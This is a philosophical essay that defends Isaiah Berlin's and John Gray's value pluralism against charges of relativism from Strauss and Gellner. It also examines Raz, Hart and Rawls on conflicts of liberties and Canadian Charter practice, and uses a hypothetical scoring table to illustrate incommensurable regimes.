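Williams made only a conditional claim, that insofar as moral experience draws us towards objectivity, the experience of ultimate conflict does so most strongly. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he had stressed how much conflicting obligations differ from conflicting factual beliefs. If I discover that one of two incompatible beliefs is true, I drop the other, but I may still feel the pull of an obligation I broke because I decided another should prevail. Williams thought this difference was a problem for moral realism.

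His remark about conflict is more useful against monists than against relativists. Many moral realists appeal to experience, saying for example that cruelty simply strikes us as wrong. They then need a special reason to dismiss the experience of irresolvable conflict as an illusion.

### Berlin's defence

Berlin had to answer the charge of relativism long before Gray wrote about him. In 1976 his friend Arnaldo Momigliano, a historian of the ancient world, argued that relativism followed from Berlin's account of Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. These eighteenth-century thinkers held that each culture has its own outlook, which outsiders should not judge by the standards of their own age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Berlin sometimes exaggerated this idea, so that everything about a people, from its laws to its dances, expresses a single character. If cultures were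 that self-contained, it is hard to see how a member of one could judge another.

Berlin replied in an essay on alleged relativism in eighteenth-century thought, later included in *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (1990). Martins (2015), in *Pluralism v. Relativism*, quotes his distinction between relativism about facts and relativism about values. According to the strongest version of relativism about facts, no one can have objective knowledge, because a person's place in society conditions everything they believe. This doctrine faces an immediate problem, since it would also apply to the belief of the person who asserts it. Berlin says that only relativism about values is at issue with Vico and Herder, and he denies that they held it. They thought that a historian with enough imagination could enter into the outlook of a distant people and see why those people lived as they did.

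Berlin also argues, in a passage Gray quotes with approval, that incompatibility between values, whether across cultures or within one person, does not entail relativism. It entails "only the notion of a plurality of values not structured hierarchically". This is correct, and it answers anyone who thinks that conflict alone proves relativism. But a relativist can also accept a plurality of values without a hierarchy, so Berlin still has to say how his view differs.

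He usually says that mutual understanding is what separates pluralism from relativism. His model of relativism is a disagreement about coffee, in which I like mine white, you like yours black, and neither of us can understand the other's preference. A pluralist, by contrast, thinks that people can understand values they do not share. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people who take milk in their coffee have no trouble understanding people who don't. Relativists, too, can understand values they do not share.

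The encyclopedia suggests that Berlin may have meant a more demanding kind of understanding. A man who stays with his family can understand why Gauguin abandoned ordinary duties for painting, because artistic achievement attracts him too, though he ranks it lower. He understands Gauguin's values as values that have some claim on him. If Berlin means this, understanding does separate him from the relativist. But this kind of understanding is much rarer than the ordinary kind, and Berlin cannot assume that we could achieve it for every culture we study.

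### Understanding and condemning

Bhikhu Parekh objected that Berlin would have to respect a system whose followers kill people to stop them from committing further sins. In his 1982 letter, Berlin denies this. He must first understand the killers, which means seeing how someone who accepted their religious premises might be drawn to what they do. He can then condemn them without reservation in terms of his own absolute values. He calls this "the heart of my non-relativistic pluralism".

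It is surprising that Berlin makes this central, because a relativist could also understand religious killers and denounce them by his own standards. Berlin comes closer to an answer later in the letter, where he says that he can "objectively" denounce a view only if it offends against the basic values that people must share to form a society and communicate. When two outlooks both respect these values, he thinks it is a mistake to ask which is objectively right. His example is Tolstoy's rejection of nineteenth-century Western culture, which Berlin's colleague Anthony Quinton found odious.

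Berlin therefore has two limits. The first, which he calls the human horizon, is a limit on what we can understand. He imagines creatures whose only aim is to destroy everything blue, with no myth, belief or pleasure to explain it, and says that he could not regard them as human. The second is a core of shared values, which people can violate while remaining perfectly intelligible. Berlin thought the Nazis were intelligible in this way, and not mad, because their choices rested on false beliefs about sub-humans, and someone who held those beliefs might have chosen as they did. He is not always consistent, since in the same letter he says that he could not empathise with Hitler if Hitler had sinned against the common code.

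Only the shared core, which Gray develops into his universal minimum, can distinguish Berlin from the relativist. It makes some condemnations valid for everyone, including the people condemned. Berlin's appeal to understanding explains only how a person can find another way of life valuable without adopting it.

### Was Berlin a moral realist?

Berlin and Gray both used the name "objective pluralism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to a 1921 paper by the philosopher A. P. Brogan. But Gray presents objective pluralism as a form of moral realism, and Berlin did not. "I am not an objective realist about values," Berlin told Parekh, adding that he had no idea what it would feel like to be one. He found it odd to imagine values existing independently of human consciousness. In his view, something is a value only if human beings choose it, or at least could choose it and remain recognisably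 human.

What he means by "objective" is less clear. In the letter he says some value judgements are so widely shared that we would think anyone who denied them mad, and he does not see how values could come nearer to objectivity than that. He knows that agreement does not usually make a belief true, and says the earth would not be flat even if everyone thought it was. But he thinks denying the most basic values is different, because we could hardly communicate with someone who did.

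The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies two accounts of objectivity in Berlin's work. On the first, liberty is an objective value simply because people in fact value it and are miserable without it. This account concedes nearly everything to relativism, since people have also valued racial purity. On the second, liberty is an objective value because human nature makes it good for human beings, whether or not they recognise it. Berlin accepted that only a minority of people in history had treated liberty as a leading ideal, but he still thought it was a genuine value for everyone, which requires the second account.

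Gray could borrow that account and give up the stronger language of realism. His case against relativism requires only moral truths that do not vary with who is judging. There are such truths if certain things are good for any creature with human needs, even if a universe without people would contain no values. He would then have to say which needs all human beings share, and this may be difficult because he describes human nature as only partly fixed and expects people to go on reinventing themselves.

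### Strauss's objection

Leo Strauss (1961) made the best-known charge of relativism against Berlin in *Relativism*. Strauss was a political philosopher who wanted to recover the ancient idea that reason can discover what is right by nature. He started from Berlin's statement in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that there should be a minimum area of personal freedom "which must on no account be violated".

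Strauss argued that Berlin faced a dilemma. If the minimum area of freedom must never be violated, Berlin is making an absolute claim, which needs an absolute basis. But Berlin had said that human ends are many and that no final standard ranks them. If he bases the claim only on people's preferences at a certain time, those preferences may change, and the area is no longer inviolable. If he appeals to human nature, he accepts the sort of universal truth that he seemed to reject. Strauss concluded that Berlin was looking for a middle position between relativism and absolutism that does not exist.

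Berlin left himself open to criticism by ending the lecture with an approving quotation from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who said that civilised people realise the "relative validity" of their convictions yet stand for them unflinchingly. Strauss replied that Berlin was treating at least this difference between the civilised and the barbarous as absolute. Thirty years later, in a 1991 letter to his editor Henry Hardy, Berlin partly withdrew the phrase, saying that it was Schumpeter's and not what he would say himself. He would say only that a conviction may be neither eternal nor universal, so that in two hundred years it might no longer seem worth dying for.

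There are more positions between absolutism and relativism than Strauss allows. "Absolute" can mean that a judgement holds for everyone, that nothing may ever outweigh it, or that we know it with certainty, and a person can accept one of these without the others. Someone may conclude from history that all human beings need some freedom, while admitting that the evidence could mislead him and that a government may sometimes have to restrict even this freedom. This is roughly Berlin's position. In a conversation published by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, he says that people can discover truth only by observation. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Strauss's pupils among others, that a special illumination called reason lets us grasp eternal truths.

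Strauss is still right to object to the words "on no account". Observation may show that people suffer badly without a private sphere, but it can hardly show that nobody should ever invade it, and Berlin himself thought that other values can outweigh liberty. The objection is weaker against Gray, who gives negative liberty no special protection. It would apply to him only if he treated the universal minimum as inviolable, but he says that the values within it can conflict too.

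Strauss's followers turned his argument into a political warning. In *Leo Strauss and the Threat of Moral Relativism*, Legenhausen describes their claim that liberals who refuse to take sides between values, because values are relative, will be unable to defend their own. He quotes Francis Fukuyama, a student of Allan Bloom, to this effect. This objection does not apply to Berlin, who did take sides. He told Parekh that he might find another outlook detestable and commit himself to fighting it, even at the risk of his life. The warning is also a poor argument against relativism, which might weaken a society's confidence and still be true, just as monism might be true despite the cruelties Berlin blamed on it.

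### Gellner's objection

Ernest Gellner, the philosopher and anthropologist, reviewed Gray's *Isaiah Berlin* for Prospect in 1995. He notes that Gray accuses Strauss of "characteristic obtuseness and perversity" for calling Berlin a relativist, and cheerfully admits to doing the same. Gellner thinks the conflict of values is a plain fact that everyone has always known. Incommensurability is a theory about this fact, which holds that no supreme principle can decide between the conflicting values, and he says that "the theory is relativism". He thinks that presenting it as the recognition of an objective truth is only a way to avoid the word "relativism".

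Gellner is right that incommensurability is a theory and not something we simply observe, since the sailor's choice has rival explanations. But he reaches his conclusion by calling any view without a supreme principle "relativism". In that sense Gray is a relativist, and so is anyone who thinks that some moral questions have no best answer. It does not follow that Gray is a relativist in the sense that would stop him from condemning slavery. He can condemn it without a supreme principle, just as a person can know that some films are bad without a rule for ranking every pair.

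Gellner then asks how pluralism applies to itself, an objection he credits to the historian Perry Anderson. Berlin recommends a politics of compromise and balance because values are plural. If this recommendation is just one more value among the others, a religious fundamentalist may reject it, since he regards compromise on matters of faith as a betrayal. If it is not, Berlin has exempted one value from his own theory without saying so.

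"Values are plural and no single standard ranks them" is a statement about values, and it can be true for everyone without contradiction, unlike "all truths are relative", which would itself have to be relative. But the recommendation of compromise is a value judgement, and pluralism alone does not support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Berlin's pluralism as guided by a humanism that puts avoiding harm first, and quotes his view that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering". This gives him a reason to offer the fundamentalist for compromising, but it is a moral reason, and the fundamentalist may think that salvation matters more. Gray meets the same difficulty when he says that politics should pursue peace and not truth, since peace is also one value among many.

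Gellner's most serious worry is that defenders of societies with slavery, gulags or gas chambers also appealed to values, such as stability, racial purity or the word of God. He dismisses the idea that a core of shared values rules out such societies, because many societies have permitted slavery and no worldwide vote has ever condemned it. This objection is strong if the core is whatever most people approve of, but weaker if it is what human beings need, since slaves need much the same things as their owners, however a society votes. Gellner also argues that people can criticise their own society only if they think independent standards are at least possible. Gray would agree, but some of what he says about culture makes this hard to see.

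### Can anyone judge a culture from outside?

In his account of political loyalty, Gray says there is "no impartial or universal standpoint" for rationally assessing the claims of all particular cultures. Any standpoint we adopt belongs to a particular form of life and expresses a historically specific identity. A few pages later, he denies that liberal and other ways of life are open only to immanent criticism, or criticism by their own standards. Some liberal societies, he says, may do worse than some non-liberal ones from the standpoint of "the universal content of human well-being". This seems to rely on the kind of universal standpoint he had just rejected.

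If the earlier passage means that no judgement is valid across cultures, Gray contradicts himself and is a relativist in that passage. But he could also mean that no standpoint lets us assess every claim of every culture and so rank them all. We could then still make some judgements across cultures, for example that a society is failing its members if it cannot protect them from violent death. The wording of his conclusion supports this reading. He doubts that the coming conflicts would be any milder if liberal societies saw their way of life as "neither better nor worse than some others, but merely different", but he clearly thinks this view would be truer than their current one. By saying "some", he leaves open that liberal life is better or worse than the rest.

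Gray's remark that every standpoint belongs to a form of life can then be about where people get their ideas, not how widely those ideas hold true. His comparison of cultures with languages illustrates the difference. A person can say in Portuguese that arsenic is poisonous, and it is also poisonous to people who speak no Portuguese. Likewise, someone raised to see cruelty as an evil may be right about cruelty everywhere.

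This reading makes the two passages consistent, but it weakens the argument Gray bases on the earlier one. He cites the lack of a universal standpoint as a reason why citizens owe loyalty to a common culture rather than to principles. If some principles hold for all human beings, a citizen could be loyal to those. Gray would have to reply that they are too few and too general to give her a reason to support this liberal state, or any liberal state.

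## Can liberal rights be kept out of conflicts between values?

A liberal could agree with Gray that ultimate values conflict and that reason cannot always rank them, but deny that this affects liberal rights. Kantian liberals who reply this way distinguish the good, which is what makes a life worth living, from the right, which is what people owe one another whatever they think about the good. They hold that pluralism is a theory of the good, while freedom of conscience belongs to the right. A government that respects this freedom need not decide whether the monk or the hero has the better life, and only has to stop each from forcing the other to change.

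Traffic rules are similar. If one driver is going to a monastery and another to a casino, nobody has to rank the two destinations to decide that both drivers should stop at a red light.

Philosophers call this the priority of the right over the good, a phrase that covers two claims. The first is that rights prevail over gains in welfare or culture. For example, Rawls (1981) writes in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that a government may not deny a group the vote on the grounds that its members might block policies needed for economic growth. The second is that we can work out what rights people have without first deciding what is good for them. Gray argues against the second claim. Someone could accept his arguments and still think that rights, once justified, should prevail over most other considerations.

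Some defenders add that pluralism helps the liberal. Utilitarians want to maximise total good, but if goods are incommensurable there is often no total to maximise, which weakens one of the main rivals to a theory of rights. Gray's opponents also take account of pluralism. Rawls says that a crucial assumption of liberalism is that citizens have incommensurable conceptions of the good, and he cites Berlin for this.

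### Rights and interests

Gray's first reply comes from Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz holds that a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. For instance, a woman has a right that her neighbour not open her letters because her interest in confiding in her friends is important enough to put him under a duty. She would also benefit if he gave her his car, but that interest does not put him under a duty. Preda (2024) explains in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons* that, for Raz, an interest grounds a right only when the reason it provides has the peremptory force of a duty. The neighbour's curiosity therefore would not justify opening the letters, even if she would hardly mind.

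If Raz is right, we cannot know what a right covers until we know which interest it protects and how much that interest matters. To decide whether the right to privacy covers a person's income as well as her letters, for example, we have to ask what people lose when others know what they earn, and people with different ideas of a good life will give different answers. Gray concludes that rights are never the foundation of a political morality, because the reasoning that leads to them includes contested judgements about well-being.

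The traffic analogy helps the Kantian less here. A red light may be neutral between drivers going to the monastery and drivers going to the casino, but setting a speed limit means deciding how to weigh getting somewhere quickly against living on a quiet street.

An objection to Raz strengthens Gray's case. *Interests, rights, and duties*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, points out that a child has the same interest in education whether or not her society can afford schools. If people have to choose between schools and food, they may have no duty to build the schools. Raz tries to answer this by distinguishing general rights, which do not entail corresponding duties, from particular rights, which do. But if the objection is sound, even a full account of the child's interests would not settle what others owe her, because we would also need to compare her interests with theirs.

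Gray overstates Raz's conclusion, however, when he credits him with showing that a rights-based political morality is impossible. According to Pomona College's outline of the argument, Raz shows only that such a morality is very unlikely. In *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), another chapter of the same book, Raz argues that autonomy requires acceptable options, that these depend on collective goods, and that some fundamental duties therefore do not derive from rights. This shows that morality contains more than rights, but not that the content of rights is uncertain, which is what Gray needs.

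Raz's theory also suggests a reply to Gray. Raz treats rights as an intermediate stage between ultimate values and particular duties, which makes them useful where people disagree about ultimate values. A devout Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because officials are poor judges of theology. Both can rely on the right without discussing well-being. Their disagreement will return in cases the right does not clearly cover, such as when parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. Raz's argument therefore supports Gray about disputed rights, but many rights are not in dispute.

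A Kantian can also reject Raz's starting point. Slavery wrongs a person even if a kind master gives him a more comfortable life than he would otherwise have had, which suggests that some rights protect a person's standing rather than his interests. Gray does not really answer this view. But the view is more convincing about slavery than about the privacy of incomes, since the principle of respecting people as free and equal does not settle whether a government should keep tax records secret.

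### Hart's criticism of Rawls

Even if liberals could define each right without a theory of the good, the rights might still conflict with one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls said that each person should have the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties compatible with a similar system for everyone. In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what "most extensive" could mean when liberties conflict.

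Suppose a meeting adopts rules of debate. Its members lose the liberty to speak whenever they like, and gain a chance of being heard. Hart thought it misleading to say that they now have more liberty. They have given up a less valuable liberty for a more valuable one, and to say so we need some way to judge the value of liberties. Counting them would not help, because we can divide any liberty as finely as we like. The freedom to publish may count as one liberty, or as a separate one for each topic and each day of the week.

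Rawls accepted the criticism that extent is a purely quantitative criterion and does not distinguish more significant liberties from less significant ones. His book had suggested a second criterion, the rational interests of a representative citizen, but Hart thought Rawls had not described these interests clearly enough for the criterion to be usable.

### Rawls's answer

In his 1981 lecture, Rawls replaced "the most extensive total system" with "a fully adequate scheme". He gave priority to a list of particular liberties, not to liberty as such: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He says these liberties are "bound to conflict with one another", so the rules that define them must fit them into one coherent scheme that is the same for every citizen.

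Rawls relies on a conception of citizens as free and equal persons with two moral powers to say how the liberties should fit together. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A liberty is more significant the more essential it is to exercising these powers, either in judging the justice of society's basic institutions or in deciding how to live. Freedom of political speech therefore has great weight, because citizens need it to judge their institutions, while libel of private persons has no special protection because it contributes nothing to that judgement.

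The scheme aims to give everyone adequate conditions for using both moral powers. It does not maximise anything, including the powers themselves. Rawls thinks it would be absurd, for example, to maximise how often people affirm their conception of the good.

Rawls also distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. Rules about who speaks when regulate speech, while a ban on arguing for a particular doctrine restricts it. Each liberty has a "central range of application" that the rules should leave intact, and Rawls thinks that in reasonably favourable conditions these ranges are compatible. A government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, never for economic efficiency or cultural excellence.

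Rawls's account of election spending shows how this works. Spending limits reduce what rich people can do to spread their political views, but help give citizens with similar talents and motivation a roughly equal chance of political influence. Rawls accepts such limits if they do not restrict the content of speech, do not put an undue burden on any group, and are a rational way to achieve their aim. He was dismayed when the US Supreme Court struck down spending limits in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). His three conditions give legislators guidance but not a complete answer, since he admits that what counts as an undue burden "is itself a question".

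### Is this only a new name for the conflict?

Some legal theorists, following Wesley Hohfeld, define a claim-right by the duty that someone else owes to its holder. They may then say that two rights cannot really conflict, because if nobody could perform both duties, at least one of the rights must be misdescribed. Gray attributes a similar view to Rawls, on which we must "contour" the basic liberties until they no longer clash. Gray thinks this only puts into legal terms what ordinary language more clearly calls a conflict of liberties.

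Gray is right that a harmonious scheme of liberties does not show that the liberties were harmonious to begin with. But Rawls does not deny that they conflict, and he offers a criterion for setting the boundaries between them. Gray therefore needs to show that the criterion fails.

His best objection is that Rawls's criterion itself ranks human interests. Someone who values obedience to God far more than the ability to revise her beliefs may not accept that a liberty matters because it helps her to revise them. Rawls replies that his conception of the person describes people as citizens and is not an ideal for their private lives. He takes up whether citizens with very different worldviews could all accept this description in his later theory of political liberalism.

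Hart showed that liberties need weights. Gray's second main reply, which he takes from Berlin, is the deeper criticism that sometimes there are no weights to find. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin quotes the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, and calls drawing the frontier of individual liberty a matter of argument, "indeed of haggling". When principles conflict one must yield, he says, but "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated". In a footnote that Gray cites, Berlin explains that liberty is hard to measure because it depends on how many options a person has, how easy they are to take up, and how much they matter to him and to his society. Berlin suggests only that there may be incommensurable kinds of freedom, which no single scale can measure, but Gray treats this as established.

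### Privacy against freedom of information

Gray's example is the conflict between privacy and freedom of information, though he does not develop it. "Freedom of information" often means a right to see government documents, which goes beyond freedom from interference. The example shows a conflict within negative liberty only if it is about the freedom to publish.

Suppose a newspaper obtains the tax records of everyone in a town and wants to print them. Publication might expose tax evasion and show some employees that they earn less than colleagues who do the same work. It would also embarrass people and help thieves choose which houses to rob. Countries have settled this question differently. Norway makes every taxpayer's income and tax public, while the United States keeps individual tax returns confidential.

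Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much tax evasion publication would prevent. More precise rules would settle some of the rest. If the records show that a minister took secret payments from a company, Rawls's criterion clearly favours publishing them, because voters need the information to judge their government. It favours privacy for a child's savings account, which has no bearing on that judgement. For the incomes of ordinary adults, Rawls might say that citizens can judge the tax system well enough from statistics. A Norwegian could answer that people trust the system more when they can check that their neighbours are paying.

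It is plausible that neither law is better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. Norway lets taxpayers see who has looked them up, which is arguably better than anonymous searches, but few people undecided between openness and secrecy would think this settles the matter. The case therefore seems to pass Raz's test for incommensurability, though vagueness or rough equality could also explain it.

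Gray's own argument for this conclusion is weaker than the tax example. He says that such conflicts have no uniquely rational solution because people with different conceptions of the good will value the liberties differently. But disagreement alone does not rule out a right answer, so Gray also needs the premise that the conceptions of the good are incommensurable, or at least that none of them gives a better answer in the particular case. The tax example does not depend on disagreement, because the difficulty remains for a single person who values both privacy and openness and knows all the facts.

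### The Canadian Charter

Gray contrasts the attempt to define conflicts away with Canada's practice. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982) guarantees its rights subject to reasonable limits, set by law, that can be justified in a free and democratic society. A Canadian court therefore asks whether the law limits a right and, if so, whether the government has justified the limit.

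The Supreme Court of Canada took this approach in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), which concerned a schoolteacher who had taught his pupils antisemitic propaganda. The judges agreed that the law against wilfully promoting hatred limited freedom of expression, but upheld it by four to three as a justified limit. A court that defined rights so that they could not clash might have reached the same result by saying that freedom of expression had never included the promotion of hatred.

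Defining the right narrowly hides a loss. The person silenced by the law is told that he never had the liberty he thought he was losing, so nobody has to explain why it was worth giving up. The Canadian method makes the loss visible and requires the government to justify it. Gray insists on acknowledging the loss when describing such laws, including Canada's. "Curbs on racist speech do not regulate speech. They curb it," he writes in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes.

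The narrow definition, however, has the advantage of showing citizens what they can rely on. A right that yields to any "reasonable" limit may offer less protection than its wording suggests, and the word "reasonable" can hide a good deal of weighing. The methods also differ less than they seem to, because Canadian courts have to decide what counts as expression before asking whether a law limits it, and they exclude violence from the start.

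Gray treats the difference as largely a matter of legal convention, but it is also substantive. The Charter allows limits for any sufficiently important public purpose, whereas Rawls allows them only for the sake of other basic liberties. He would permit restrictions on the content of political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions could no longer work or protect themselves, and he thought the United States had never faced one, even during the Civil War. His theory therefore appears to rule out a ban on racist political advocacy. Because this is a definite answer, Gray cannot object here that Rawls's theory leaves the question open. He has to argue that the answer is wrong, or that Canada's is no less reasonable.

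The practice of Canadian courts does not support the claim that liberties are incommensurable. In the last part of the test for justifying a limit on a right, judges decide whether the limit's benefits are proportionate to the harm it does to that right. They openly recognise a conflict, but they assume that they can compare the two sides.

### How much do theories leave open?

Gray concludes that any general theory leaves the structure of basic liberties "massively underdetermined", meaning that the theory's principles fit many different sets of liberties. He cannot mean every theory, because a utilitarian theory might fix every detail by requiring whatever maximises welfare. Gray would say that it does so only by ignoring pluralism, so his claim has to be that every theory which respects the plurality of values leaves the structure open.

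Conflict alone does not show this. Gray also needs many conflicts over important matters to have no best solution.

"Massively" could refer to the number of acceptable schemes or to how much they differ. A theory that leaves only ten independent questions open, each with two acceptable answers, permits 1,024 schemes, so under-determination is almost certainly massive in number. But all 1,024 schemes might forbid torture, protect criticism of the government and let people change their religion, and differ only on matters such as tax records and the length of election campaigns.

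Rawls could accept much of this. He says his principles fix only the general form and content of the liberties, and that constitution-makers, legislators and judges must specify the details. He leaves the choice between private and social ownership of the means of production to each country's traditions and circumstances. He also describes his theory as a guiding framework, not a method for answering lawyers' questions. Rawls and Gray disagree mainly about the central ranges of the liberties, which Rawls thinks are compatible. To refute him, Gray needs cases in which one liberty can keep its central range only if another loses part of its own. Racist propaganda may be such a case, because it is political speech but can frighten the people it attacks out of taking part in politics.

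More precise rights would settle some conflicts, as in the tax example, which separated ministers from children. But somebody has to decide where to draw each new line, and in the hardest cases the original disagreement returns. Rawls warns that too long a list of basic liberties would bring back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" he wanted to avoid.

Other conflicts can be settled without further precision, because one liberty clearly outweighs the other. The freedom to criticise a government without going to prison matters far more than an official's freedom from embarrassment. Following the legal scholar Harry Kalven, Rawls argues that no society is free if it punishes people for defaming the government, whereas a society can ban obscenity or allow it without changing its basic character. Someone can accept this ranking without being able to rank every liberty.

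Gray may be right that hard cases are "the rule, not the exception, in political life", but it does not follow that most questions about liberty are hard. Disputes about liberty reach parliaments and supreme courts largely because they are difficult, while easy cases attract no attention. For example, nobody in Britain campaigns over whether the police may read everyone's diaries.

The way Rawls reaches his firmest conclusions gives Gray a better argument. Rawls describes the central range of political speech using fixed points from the history of American constitutional law rather than a general definition: no crime of seditious libel, almost no censorship before publication, and full protection for people who advocate revolution. Gray can argue that these conclusions depend largely on a particular tradition, and that a country with a different history might reasonably start from different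 fixed points. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants one detailed scheme of liberties for every society, but less so for a judge or legislator in a single country, who can use the theory and the tradition together.

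## What does it mean to say that political values are under-determined?

The idea of under-determination is familiar from the philosophy of science. Suppose a scientist has accurately measured two points on a curve, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through both points, but so does the parabola y = x², along with infinitely many other curves. The measurements exclude many possibilities, such as y = x + 1, but they under-determine the curve because they do not single one out.

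Whether a choice is under-determined depends on what we use to make it. A third measurement, at x = 2, would distinguish the line from the parabola, because the line gives 2 there and the parabola gives 4. Even without that measurement, most scientists would say that at most one of these curves is the true one. Some philosophers have argued that several theories would fit even all the evidence we could ever collect, which is a much stronger claim than that several theories fit today's evidence.

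Moral principles can be true for everyone and rule out some political arrangements, but still under-determine which to adopt because they fit more than one of those that remain. In the 1995 essay, Gray says that the universal minimum, which includes freedom from the threat of violent death, under-determines liberal ways of life. He compares this minimum to what Hart called "the minimum content of natural law". Similarly, a city's building code applies to every house and rules out some designs, but doesn't determine which of the permitted designs to build.

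### Gray's three points

Gray argues that parts of the universal minimum can conflict with one another, and that some of these conflicts are between incommensurable values. For example, a judge sentencing a repentant thief may have to give up some justice for the sake of mercy, or some mercy for the sake of justice, and Gray says that here "reason deserts us". He thinks the classical tradition of natural law denied this. If Gray is right about such conflicts, even a ruler who cared only about the minimum would have to choose how to combine its parts. The example shows less than he says, since judges can often see that mercy is right for a hungry first offender and wrong for a man who will rob again next week. But some cases in between plausibly have no best sentence.

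Gray infers that societies will settle such conflicts differently, according to their traditions. He adds that most of the regimes in history that met the minimum, "probably the vast majority", were not liberal. Whether this is true depends on how demanding the minimum is. Even if it is true, it shows at most that people can live decently without liberal institutions, though they might have lived better with them.

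Gray claims that a liberal regime may meet the minimum less well than a non-liberal one, and he expects liberals to find this claim the most threatening. He imagines a state that protects freedom of speech and conscience, and holds its rulers to account, but whose cities are so violent that many people cannot live a decent life there. A regime without those freedoms might protect its subjects better. Gray says only that such a judgement would be "intelligible and defensible", because some of the goods involved may be incommensurable.

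A traditional liberal could accept this fairly easily. He can admit that a badly governed liberal state is worse than a well-governed authoritarian one and still think that the best regime would be liberal, just as someone who thinks that cars are faster than bicycles can admit that a car with a flat tyre is slower than a bicycle. To challenge his view, Gray would have to show that some non-liberal regimes do at least as well as the best liberal ones, or that liberal freedoms themselves cause the disorder.

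Gray first treats the minimum as a threshold that a regime either meets or does not. When he says that one regime meets it better than another, he also treats it as a scale, which can rank regimes that are all above the threshold.

### Four regimes

A standard can rank some regimes without picking out a best one. For example, four regimes could each receive scores from 0 to 10 on three parts of the minimum, with a floor of 3 for each part.

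| Regime | Security | Fair procedure | Protection from cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an orderly one-party state with fairly honest courts | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| B: a liberal democracy with excellent courts and a good deal of crime | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C: a weak liberal state whose police and courts barely work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: a police state with safe streets and secret trials | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Here, one regime is better than another if it scores at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. C is therefore worse than both A and B. Neither A nor B is better than the other, because A is more secure and B has fairer procedures. D is unacceptable because it falls below the floor on fair procedure. Without that floor, D would not be ruled out, because it has the highest score for security and so no other regime is better than it.

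A and B are unranked rather than tied. Suppose A's police improve and its security score rises from 8 to 9. The improved A is better than the old A but still no better than B. Raz uses this pattern to identify incommensurable options.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, describes the same structure. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. A and B are both maximal here, but neither is optimal. Sen points out that this ranking leaves no question unanswered, since "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A" are both false. There is no best regime, and he sees no logical reason why there has to be one.

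The example also shows why a liberal need not worry about Gray's violent cities. A is better than C, even though C is liberal and A is not. But B is also liberal, and nothing in the table is better than B.

A monist would say that there is a correct way to combine the columns, though monists may disagree about what it is. If all three columns count equally, A and B tie at 19, so the improved A would be better than B. If security counts double, A wins by 27 to 24 even without the improvement.

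A relativist would say that A is better by the standards of people who prize order, that B is better by the standards of people who prize fair trials, and that there is no more to say. She has to treat D the same way, because the floor is also somebody's standard. If the people of D think secret trials are proper, she cannot say that D is unacceptable for everyone.

A moral sceptic would say that nobody knows any of this, including whether D is worse than B, but she need not deny that there is a best regime.

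Gray would say that D is unacceptable whatever its citizens believe, and that C is worse than A and B. Neither A nor B is better than the other, and they are not equally good, so a society could reasonably live under either.

Gray's position is most easily confused with that of someone who agrees with him about C and D but cannot decide between A and B. This person thinks one of them may well be better but does not know which, whereas Gray thinks neither is better. Rodríguez-Fontenla explains that Gray attributes our failure to reach rational agreement mainly to the values themselves, which are plural and conflicting, and not to any defect in our knowledge of them.

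The numbers simplify in a way that a pluralist would resist. They make it look as if a point of security is worth the same as a point of fair procedure, and as if the columns can be added up. Even a single column can hide a conflict, since a police force strong enough to protect people from criminals may itself endanger them.

The rule for comparing regimes is also crude, because it leaves regimes unranked too easily. A fifth regime that scores 3, 6 and 6 has slightly fairer procedures than A and far worse security. Most people would think A better, but the rule does not rank them. We can improve the rule by supposing that no exact weights are correct but that some are absurd. For example, we could let each of the other columns count between half and twice as much as fair procedure, and call one regime better than another only if it comes out ahead on every permitted weighting. If fair procedure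 has a weight of 1 and security a weight of *s*, A's lead over the fifth regime is 5*s* − 1, which is positive on every permitted weighting, so A is better. Its lead over B is 3*s* − 3, which is positive if security counts for more than fair procedure and negative if it counts for less, so A and B are still unranked.

This is closer to what Gray needs. Rodríguez-Fontenla finds that Gray accepts in his later work that some ways of life are better than others, depending on how well they achieve universal goods and limit universal evils, although none is best. She calls such comparisons "blurred", which fairly describes a ranking that holds only when the difference is large enough.

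### Could there still be a best regime?

Gray conflates the claim that the universal minimum does not pick out a single regime with the claim that no further moral truth does. Two regimes may both meet the minimum while one is better for reasons unrelated to it, just as some qualified doctors are much better than others even though all have passed their examinations. So there could be a best regime even if the minimum under-determines the choice. To rule out a best regime, Gray has to show that moral truths beyond the minimum also leave the choice open.

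Suppose it is good for adults everywhere to have a say in who governs them. We can add a column for self-government, in which A scores 2 and B scores 9. B is now better than A on every permitted weighting. Even if security counts double and self-government only half, A gains 6 points on security but loses 3 on procedures and 3.5 on self-government, so B is ahead by half a point. A still meets the minimum, which has not changed.

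Gray can reply by adding a column for solidarity. Perhaps people in A have a solidarity that life in B has eroded, so A scores 8 and B scores 3. A and B are then unranked again, because the result depends on how much weight solidarity gets relative to self-government. Gray's conclusion therefore requires incommensurable goods beyond the minimum, including some that liberal societies lack.

Gray does believe that some genuine forms of human flourishing depend on non-liberal social structures, and that in liberal societies they disappear or survive only as "pale shadows of themselves". But this is a separate premise, which does not follow from the fact that the minimum leaves room for many regimes, and the essay gives little detail about what these forms of flourishing are.

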